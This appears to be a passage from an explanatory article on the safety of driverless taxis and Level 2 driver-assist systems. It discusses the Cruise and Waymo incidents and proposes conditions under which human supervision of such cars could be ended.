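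On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but here it did harm because the software hadn't detected that she was under the car. A human driver would probably have stopped and got out to look.

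Driverless cars also fail in familiar situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars after some passed school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo updated the software.

### Do unknown unknowns require a human in the seat?

Unforeseen situations do not always require a human in the driver's seat. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without one, with a low rate of serious crashes. They must have encountered many situations that no engineer had listed, and often coped by slowing down or stopping.

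Driverless cars still rely on people. Remote staff answer questions, field crews collect stranded cars, and police officers sometimes have to move them. They deal with unforeseen situations after the car has stopped, when a delay of several minutes is usually inconvenient rather than deadly. A Level 2 driver has to deal with such situations at speed, sometimes within a second or two. A car therefore needs a person in the seat if it cannot reliably reach a state in which it can safely wait for help.

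Waymo's record therefore doesn't excuse a Level 2 driver from watching. Ford's BlueCruise may not brake for a stationary car at 70 mph, and Full Self-Driving relies on cameras that glare can blind without a warning. Neither Ford nor Tesla gives its Level 2 customers remote staff who can help the car past an obstacle.

Supervision could end sooner on some roads than on others. A carmaker might begin with slow motorway traffic in good weather, where stopping is relatively safe, and add faster roads later. For each set of conditions, it would need to:

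1. record every intervention by a supervising driver and simulate what the car would otherwise have done
2. show that the resulting crash rate, including the simulated crashes, is no worse than that of human drivers on the same roads in similar cars
3. show that the car can detect when it is leaving those conditions, and can continue safely until the user takes over or the car has stopped
4. run a limited number of cars without supervision and publish the crashes, the mileage and the times they got stuck.

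The second step sets only a minimum. A system that is safer than a human driver could be safer still with a supervisor, if the supervisor catches some of its remaining errors and seldom causes new ones. Society might accept the extra crashes that come with removing supervisors in return for letting people read or sleep, as it accepts the extra deaths that come with higher speed limits, but the carmaker should not decide this alone. If supervisors eventually caught almost nothing, or if their mistaken interventions caused more crashes than the supervisors prevented, there would be no safety reason to keep them.
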